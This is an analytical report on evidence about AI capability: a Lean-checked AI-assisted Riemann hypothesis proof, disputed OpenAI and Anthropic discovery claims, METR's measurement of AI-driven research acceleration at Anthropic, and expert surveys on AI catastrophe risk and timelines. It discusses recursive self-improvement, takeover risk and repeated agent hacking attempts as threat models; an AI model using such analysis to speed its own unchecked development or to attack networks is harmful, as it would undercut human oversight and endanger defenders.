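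People checking a formal proof must first ask whether the code states the right theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line version in Lean that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as grammatical, but no valid proof of it can exist. A more dangerous mistake would make the statement true but much easier to prove than the real theorem, because Lean's kernel would then accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

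This question was unusually easy to settle for the Riemann hypothesis because the formal statement was written before the proof. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had already reported a statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the library of mathematics that Lean users maintain, so nobody could have adjusted the wording to suit the later proof.

The other questions are whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether the proof is valid. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two independent tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement. Several proof-checking kernels, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof, which matters because Lean had a bug in 2026 that undermined its guarantee. Two of these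 kernels have been formally proved unable to accept an invalid proof.

On 21 November the two communities declared "full confidence" in the result. The Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed their statement. Some of the longest checks were still running the next day, and Maier noted that Kevin Buzzard, a leading expert on formal proof, was waiting for one of them.

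The evidence has since become stronger. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length. The next day, Rubinstein (2026) reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six kernels had accepted this version. The code also proves a version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. It does not cover all the wider families of functions sometimes included under the name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis".

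Understanding has progressed much more slowly. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, written with the help of several AI models, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 other statements and doesn't fully prove any of them. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Persiflage disagrees, arguing that a proof and an understanding of it are now separate and that Alpöge would have been wrong to throw the proof away. Persiflage seems right about mathematics, where publication lets everyone start studying the argument. Conrad's complaint would be more serious in engineering, because people who don't understand why a design works may not notice when they use it in conditions where it fails.

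Conrad had also supervised Alessandro Masullo, whose unfinished proof of about 900 pages, written without AI, appeared the same day. Conrad found it credible, but Masullo said it wasn't fit to submit. Readers using AI soon reported problems with it, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each of seven "Millennium" problems, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as open on 24 November. Its rules require a proof to be published in a suitable outlet and generally accepted by mathematicians, with at least two years between publication and the award. If a journal publishes the proof in 2027, Alpöge can't receive the prize before 2029. A government deciding whether AI has surpassed mathematicians shouldn't wait for the award, because the rules set a cautious standard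 for giving a prize and the Lean checks already leave very little doubt that the theorem is true.

### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

On 8 September, OpenAI had claimed a solution to a different Millennium problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can break down after a finite time. OpenAI announced that its agents had proved that a smooth flow can break down this way when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The announcement came with a version of the proof in Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the result among the theorems that people or AI systems have completely formalised.

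Business Today, citing The Guardian, reports that the work involved $15 million and 10,000 AI systems, and describes the result as solving part of the prize problem. That is 15 times the prize money but only about a hundredth of the $1.7 billion a year that even a fairly sceptical government could justify spending on AI safety. The sum is a poor guide to what the next great theorem would cost, partly because OpenAI did not start from nothing.

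Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted about progress he and Alpöge had made. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* traces their approach to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to ETV Bharat, OpenAI said it took up the problem after hearing that rivals were close to solving it. Buckmaster said OpenAI reached its answer by the same route that he and Alpöge had been following with the help of Claude and OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. OpenAI denies critics' claims that it used unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its AI tools.

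Buckmaster also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". A Lean check tests whether a proof is valid, not where its ideas came from, so it can't settle this dispute. Even if OpenAI took nothing improperly, knowing that a famous problem was close to a solution would have made it much easier to decide where to spend $15 million. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result of their own, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

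In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena, so roughly 400 had no formal check. Three of those have been retracted because of a sign error. That is less than 1%, but it counts only errors found so far.

Even when a paper comes with Lean code, the code may not prove its main theorem. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that in around 38 cases the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open question in algebra since 1960, but the code proves only a corollary. The code for the other 250 or so theorems does state the main result, but by 12 November nobody had systematically run Xena's tests on it. Xena has no reason to think that it would fail. OpenAI never claimed that all the code proved the main theorems, but readers would be wrong to count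 all 722 papers, or even all 290 theorems, as formally verified.

The statement of a formally proved theorem can be hard to check. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in a library written by AI, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to translate mathematics into Lean, but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

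Human experts can sometimes understand AI results quickly. An AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement about the same zeros, also appeared in October. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that specialists have already worked through it.

### A disputed enzyme

Anthropic's claim to a discovery in biology is harder to assess. Reuters reported that in September 2026 the company said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. A research group in Copenhagen objected that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

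Even if the Copenhagen group is right, the enzyme system could be real and useful, but its discovery would mainly show that Claude can help people with an idea they already have. That is a much smaller achievement than finding the system unaided. The group's conversations with Claude could show what the group and Claude each contributed. Anthropic could also give a copy of Claude only the published data and see whether it proposes the same system. Without such evidence, the enzyme system is a poor example of AI surpassing biologists.

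The Navier–Stokes dispute also concerns unpublished ideas, but anyone with enough computing power can check the final result. Biologists have to repeat the experiments to check a result, which takes longer and requires the right materials and skills.

### From proofs to engineering, weapons and medicine

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the Riemann proof is a warning about much more than mathematics. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, he argues that the methods behind it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compares the proof to a company announcing that it has produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That uranium isn't enriched enough for a bomb, but the same process might soon produce uranium that is.

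Nobody knows whether the methods that produced a mathematical proof will work as well in other fields. Understanding AI suggests that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. It also takes seriously the possibility that the methods will carry over, because improving AI models involves mathematical optimisation that looks similar to solving mathematical problems. But there is no quick way to test a choice of what to build next, so the proof doesn't establish that AI progress will sustain its own acceleration.

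The case that AI progress in mathematics will transfer to other fields is strongest in software and chip design. Engineers already use formal verification to confirm that chip designs work, and researchers in France have used it to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits, as Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. Microsoft originally developed Lean to check software, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

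AI has also made formal proofs much easier to produce. Hales reports that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. Anthropic produced 13 million lines proving Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Lines of code are a bad measure of difficulty, as the shortened Riemann proof shows, but the work took much less human time.

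This could improve defence against cyberattack. A government could pay for AI to rewrite the most important software in banks, hospitals and power grids and prove that it lacks whole classes of flaws. The proofs would cover only the properties someone had thought to specify, so an attacker could still trick an employee into giving away a password. The same AI might help attackers find flaws in software that nobody has rewritten, which is a reason to start soon.

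Medicine gives a much weaker case for transfer. When AI proposes many ideas and most are wrong, the cost of finding a right one depends heavily on the cost of checking:

cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of a check) ÷ chance that an attempt works.

Suppose each attempt by an AI costs $10 and one in 1,000 works. If a computer can check each attempt for $1, a success costs $11,000. If each check is a $50,000 laboratory experiment, a success costs about $50 million, and making the AI ten times cheaper hardly changes that. Raising the chance of success to one in ten would reduce the cost to about $500,000. When ideas must be tested in a laboratory, better judgement about what to try therefore saves far more money than cheaper AI.

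Claude's suggestion of √X looks like good judgement, since a mathematician has to guess the right approach before proving that it works. This is the best reason to think the Riemann result might matter for medicine. But Alpöge's note doesn't record how many bad suggestions came before the good one, and bad suggestions do far less harm in mathematics than in a hospital. A new drug also still needs trials in people.

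AI's success in mathematics and programming is a serious warning about cyberattacks, because they too give quick feedback. Biological and chemical weapons require materials and practical skill that a mathematical proof doesn't provide. However, a terrorist needs less certainty than a drug company, because a weapon that works only sometimes can still kill many people. Governments can therefore learn little from the Riemann proof about how close AI is to helping with such weapons.

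The theorem has no immediate practical applications, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, and it doesn't break the encryption that protects online banking. RSA encryption is secure because it is hard to find which primes were multiplied together, and knowing roughly how many primes there are doesn't help with that.

The Riemann proof was so easy to trust because experts had agreed on a formal statement of the hypothesis long before anybody proved it. For AI safety, nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for an AI to do what people intend, and even a two-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem can contain a serious mistake. AI mathematicians could still prove narrower claims, such as that a program can't reach files outside its permitted area. A safety budget could pay people to identify and write down more such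 claims for AI to prove.

Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, considers it lucky that AI surpassed humans at research before it could act independently across the real world. Snider therefore expects advanced AI sooner but sees no reason to raise the probability of catastrophe. This is reassuring only if people use the time before AI can act independently to make it safer, and AI could shorten that time by speeding up its own development.

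Even on Snider's view, the proof could justify spending more each year. In the earlier example, a 1% risk spread over 20 years justified about $170 billion a year if the elasticity was 0.1. If the same risk is spread over ten years instead, the figure doubles to $340 billion. But a ten-year programme leaves less time to train researchers, and if that halves the elasticity, the figure returns to $170 billion.

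## Measurements of research speed inside AI companies

Both sides of the argument look first to AI research for signs that machines are replacing human researchers. The work happens on computers, companies can quickly test whether a new method helps, and their staff get the strongest models before anyone else. If AI can't replace researchers under these conditions, it is unlikely to replace biologists soon. If it can, recursive self-improvement could begin before AI has changed other sciences much, leaving less time for safety work.

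Nearly all the data come from the companies, because that is where the research happens. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admits in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that outsiders find it hard to judge the speed of the work. The companies also have a stake in the results. When Anthropic let outsiders measure its progress in the autumn of 2026, it was preparing what could be the largest public share sale ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic had an incentive to show fast progress, which investors like, but also an incentive to show slower progress, because it had promised costly precautions if progress became too fast.

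### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The outsiders came from METR, which worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. METR is funded by donations and takes no pay from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff saw test scores for released and unreleased models, data on training and staffing, and employee surveys, and that they interviewed about 15 employees. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models, and Anthropic turned down a small number of their data requests.

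METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called the estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that members of METR's team disagreed.

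The main public evidence is a graph of Anthropic models' scores on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, but Rodriguez reports in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that almost all of them were close to two.

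Three models that Anthropic hasn't released make a large difference to the graph, raising the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks they rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos in early 2026, and otherwise kept its old pace. The public models alone could support that interpretation.

The philosopher Toby Ord still sees a one-off jump. Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, which usually brings a one-time gain, and he calculates that without that gain progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the acceleration. Both can be right, because compute can grow at a steady average rate and still increase in large steps. Results from a few more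 models would show whether the faster progress continues.

METR also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. One explanation is that Anthropic had been behind its rivals and caught up. Another is that its rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests. Catching up would matter a lot for predicting when a danger will arrive, because a company can copy known methods quickly and then slow down once it catches up. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli expected public data to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it, so catching up probably doesn't explain all of the result.

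### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. It thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. According to Rodriguez, a burst of hiring, a store of new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but can't explain why it has lasted. This argument works well against a single breakthrough but less well against spending, which can keep rising every month. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI.

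Progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, which supports METR's account. Researchers told METR that AI had greatly sped up their own areas, and one described finding promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked. But METR also heard that AI mostly helped as an assistant and rarely made important contributions on its own.

Staff reported much larger gains in informal polls. Those using Anthropic's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a person's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. In May,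 METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers.

Even if the polls were accurate, they would be compatible with METR's estimate. Suppose AI makes part of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest, such as waiting for a training run, as slow as before:

overall speed = 1 ÷ (share of work not helped + share helped ÷ 12).

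If AI helps with 55% of the work, the overall speed doubles. The earlier sixfold gain would already have made the company 1.8 times as fast, so the doubling in the polls would have added little. Even an infinitely fast assistant would make it only 2.2 times as fast. On these numbers, Anthropic could accelerate much further only if AI took over work it doesn't yet help with. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data for the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and isn't confident.

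Measures of output have a similar problem. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines of code ignores their quality.

### Anthropic's own line

The threshold Anthropic has set itself is the point at which AI lets it make two years of research progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its AI development.

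In August Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the leading indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also judged that the public report understated the acceleration.

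In September, Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration driven by AI. Its document on Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz.

METR's figures conflict with this less than they seem to. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be working 1.2 times as fast as before. AI has then multiplied its speed by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, which is still below the threshold. At the top of METR's range, where the pace has tripled, the same calculation gives 2.1. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold therefore depends on where in that range its true pace falls, and on whether one counts all the progress or only the part due to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it has. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said so too, in a filing for its share sale, based on its current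 pace and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic did not say in the filing what it would do beyond evaluating the implications.

The episode shows a risk for any government that ties its safety budget to a threshold. When the best outside assessment gives a range of 1.3 to 3, a company can honestly report for months that it hasn't reached 2. A government would do better to treat the threshold as met once the upper part of the range passes it, and leave it to the company to prove otherwise.

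Anthropic publishes another measure that is closer to the trigger MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, which is AI automating half the work of machine learning researchers. It reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. If the share kept rising by about four percentage points a month, it would pass half in early 2027. But people still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. The share could also rise because Claude leads many small jobs. McCandlish cites METR's conclusion that AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model. That could still be true when Claude's share reaches 50%.

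### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing the important evidence it had to leave out.

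Outsiders can therefore examine the graph of test scores, but not most of METR's reasons for the 80% figure. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the scores weren't METR's main reason for believing in the acceleration, so correcting them doesn't overturn its conclusion. That is a fair reply, but it can't persuade anyone who doesn't already trust METR. Much of the evidence that outsiders can't see also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

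McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but he defends them because the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the danger. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, calls the secrecy irresponsible in *The Real World vs the Graphs* and wants companies to compete to be more open. McCandlish's argument is a good reason not to publish the details, but it doesn't justify keeping them from every government. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators, or experts working for them, could then study the full report without passing its methods to Anthropic's rivals. This review would cost almost nothing compared with a safety budget that might depend on its findings.

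### How often OpenAI's agents succeed alone

In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI said the public needs to know how AI drives research inside AI companies to have a say in how the technology develops. The same weekend, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

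An update in November gave success rates for agents working without help on the company's own research tasks. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The agents improved quickly but still failed at most tasks in both groups. The "intern" evidently depends heavily on human direction. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data had needed a person to step in.

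OpenAI divided research into six phases, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. AI agents wrote code, ran experiments and fixed technical faults that had once gone to support staff, but they rarely did high-level planning. They may plan badly, or researchers may prefer to keep the most interesting part of the job. Controlled tests give some support to the first explanation, since METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests of ability useful.

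### Do real tasks contradict the charts?

Naam argues that these records contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. He finds that the 80% time horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions, impossible requests and faulty tools. Forecasters often estimate time horizons from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, assuming that the horizon doubles with about every five points. Naam finds that this method gives horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid takeoff from the AI Futures Project, is off by a factor of more than 100. The project revised its forecast after METR's report.

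He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the trend in the charts. This claim is the more important one because, if real work and tests improved at the same rate, a 33-fold gap would be a delay of only about five doublings, or 18 months at the 3.6-month doubling time reported from METR's newest tests.

Part of the gap comes from which people AI is compared with. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's researchers presumably know their own code well. If the full factor of ten applied, the gap would shrink to a factor of about three at OpenAI (less than two doublings) and about four at Google (about two doublings).

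The choice of success rate matters even more. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's figures gives a rough comparison, assuming the tasks in the two groups are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| OpenAI's agents working alone | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

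The 80% figures are much less reliable, because they describe tasks far shorter than any in the two groups, but they are close to Naam's. They also show how the same records can support both sides, since the agents got much better at completing hard tasks some of the time but only slightly better at completing easy ones almost every time.

An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the October curve, that would cut the agent's measured 80% horizon by about two-thirds, but its 50% horizon by less than a third. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, but it relies on an estimate of how many requests were impossible.

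METR can give every model the same tasks, but OpenAI's researchers choose new ones every day. Help Net Security reports that these researchers have been giving agents longer and more complex tasks. If people respond to better agents by giving them harder or vaguer tasks, success rates will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. But vague requests are a large part of real research, so a test that leaves them out will overstate how close AI is to replacing a researcher.

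The measures also differ in how they account for human help, which may be the main reason Anthropic could be moving twice as fast with agents that often fail alone. For example, an agent might succeed 46% of the time at a task that would take a researcher three hours by herself, and she might need 15 minutes to give the instructions and check the result. If a failed attempt leaves an hour of repairs, the task takes her about 47 minutes on average, and she works almost four times as fast. With the same success rate, if she has to start again after each failure, the average is nearly two hours, and she works 1.6 times as fast. A company could find out which case is closer to the truth by recording how many minutes people spend on each task, or by giving the newest model to randomly chosen projects and comparing their progress with the rest.

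So Naam's evidence counts against forecasts that AI will soon do research without people, but it doesn't refute METR's estimate, which mostly describes people working with AI. It also provides little information about Anthropic, because he lacks most of the company's data. METR's estimate doesn't show that AI can do whole research projects. It is based on scores from tasks that are easy to check, and progress on messier work may have been slower. Progress may also have been faster than the tests suggest, since METR observes that improvement in mathematics scores hasn't sped up much even as AI has helped solve some of the field's most famous problems.

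### How much time each reading leaves

Suppose Anthropic would have built a dangerous model in eight years at its old pace. The model would arrive in about six years if progress stays 1.3 times as fast, in four years at twice the old pace, and in less than three at three times the pace. The low end of METR's range would still leave time to train new safety researchers and see some of their work finished before the model arrived, but the high end might not. METR also can't rule out much faster progress within six months. That would depend on whether AI's contribution keeps growing faster than discoveries get harder, and 11 weeks of evidence is too little to tell.

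Naam's reading leaves more time before AI can run research by itself. At OpenAI's 80% success rate, the horizon must double about five times to go from 16 minutes to an eight-hour working day. That would take eight years at one doubling every 19 months, but only two if the 80% horizon starts to grow as quickly as the 50% horizon has. A government that accepted the slower figure could build up a safety programme gradually, and would waste less money on rushed hiring. It should also watch the 80% horizon closely, because faster growth would remove most of its reason for waiting.

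The unreliability of AI agents is much less reassuring when the concern is misuse. A researcher whose agent is wrong two times in three has to check every answer, but a hacker can just try again. If an agent had a 35% chance of breaking into a network and each attempt were independent, it would have an 88% chance of getting in at least once in five attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and a failed one may alert the defenders, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, banks need defences in place before agents can succeed 80% of the time.

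## Surveys and forecasts of the danger and its date

Tests and company records show what AI can do now. To set a safety budget, a government also needs to know how likely a catastrophe is and when machines will surpass human researchers. It can rely only on people's judgements for both. The two questions need separate treatment because how soon someone expects superhuman AI doesn't determine how dangerous they think it will be. Someone could expect it next year and think it harmless, for example.

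### How likely a catastrophe is

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament held from June to October 2022. Experts on various dangers debated with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, to try to settle how likely those dangers were. One question was how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median superforecaster answered about 2% and the median AI specialist 12%.

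Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the organisers hoped teamwork and cash prizes would bring the superforecasters and experts closer to agreement, but the two groups didn't converge in most risk categories. One likely reason is that nobody could learn during the tournament who was right about 2100. A forecaster who starts from how rarely predictions of doom come true and a specialist who starts from a way AI could kill people can argue for months without finding a fact that would change either's mind. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, which left fewer experts to persuade the other group.

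The institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked the panel almost the same question as before. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the answers for slow and rapid AI progress. A Bloomberg column, republished in Greek by Insider.gr as *Bloomberg*, gives the overall answers.

| Median chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
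|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.1% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| AI experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The superforecasters' estimate for 2100 hardly changed over four years of fast AI progress, though their estimate for 2030 rose tenfold. The experts' estimate for 2100 fell by more than half, but the two groups of experts were different, so the drop doesn't show that anyone became less worried. Experts and superforecasters now differ by only about a factor of two, while the experts' own estimate varies by a factor of five depending on how fast AI progresses. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. A figure closer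 to 10% than to 5% therefore better fits the expectation that machines will soon surpass scientists.

AI researchers give higher estimates when AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed them since 2016, asks about the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In its latest survey, conducted in December 2024 but not published until September 2026, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). A quarter of researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, takes this spread as a sign that the field can't agree on anything.

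The median had doubled from 5% a year earlier, but the mean had risen only from 16.2%. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a modest change of opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. Opinion may have moved further since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the strongest AI. In December 2024, only 34% wanted slower progress.

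The panel's question and AI Impacts' question cover different disasters. If AI helped somebody release a disease that killed a fifth of humanity, that would count under the panel's question but probably not under AI Impacts'. A permanent machine takeover that left everybody alive would count under AI Impacts' question but probably not under the panel's. AI Impacts' question also has no deadline.

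Other headlines use the word "catastrophe" much more loosely. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports on a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. The study's 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause one by 2030. The panel's experts put the figure by 2030 at 0.3%, but the study's looser definition makes the difference much less alarming than it looks.

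The personal estimates widely reported in September 2026 are no easier to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

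### When machines will surpass researchers

Forecasts of the date range from next year to the end of the century, partly because forecasters have different machines in mind.

| Forecast | What AI must be able to do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Replace all the human researchers at an AI company | 2027 |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | Pass a two-hour test of conversation with a suspicious judge, and meet other criteria | 2032 |
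| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Outperform a strong professional at nearly all the work of every desk job | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To count, a system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and beat nine professionals in ten at 90% or more of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if AGI does arrive by then. Treated as one person's forecast, these answers give a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by about 2057. The superforecasters'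 median date was 2047, compared with the experts' 2050.

AI could surpass scientists well before it meets this definition. A machine that made better discoveries than any chemist would not meet it if the machine was a poor lawyer or cost ten times as much as the chemist. The investment argument doesn't depend on AI mastering every desk job, so 2050 is not the experts' date for the danger.

Definitions can't explain all of the disagreement, though. AI Impacts' "every task" is a stricter standard than the panel's because it includes physical work, yet its date is eight years earlier. AI Impacts' own two dates also conflict. It defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than workers. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the date for every occupation shouldn't be 56 years later than the date for every task. AI Impacts doesn't know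 why the gap is so large. Respondents may picture software when they read "task" and a robot nurse when they read "occupation".

The most important forecast for the argument about urgency is the one for 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. By their definition, this happens when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team in the world without AI. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

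They changed their minds mainly because METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Their simplest method extends the recent trend in how well AI judges which experiments are worth running, and gives July or September 2027. Another extends Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI helps them, and gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulated histories that match METR's estimate, and a later date when the histories must also match slower progress in May.

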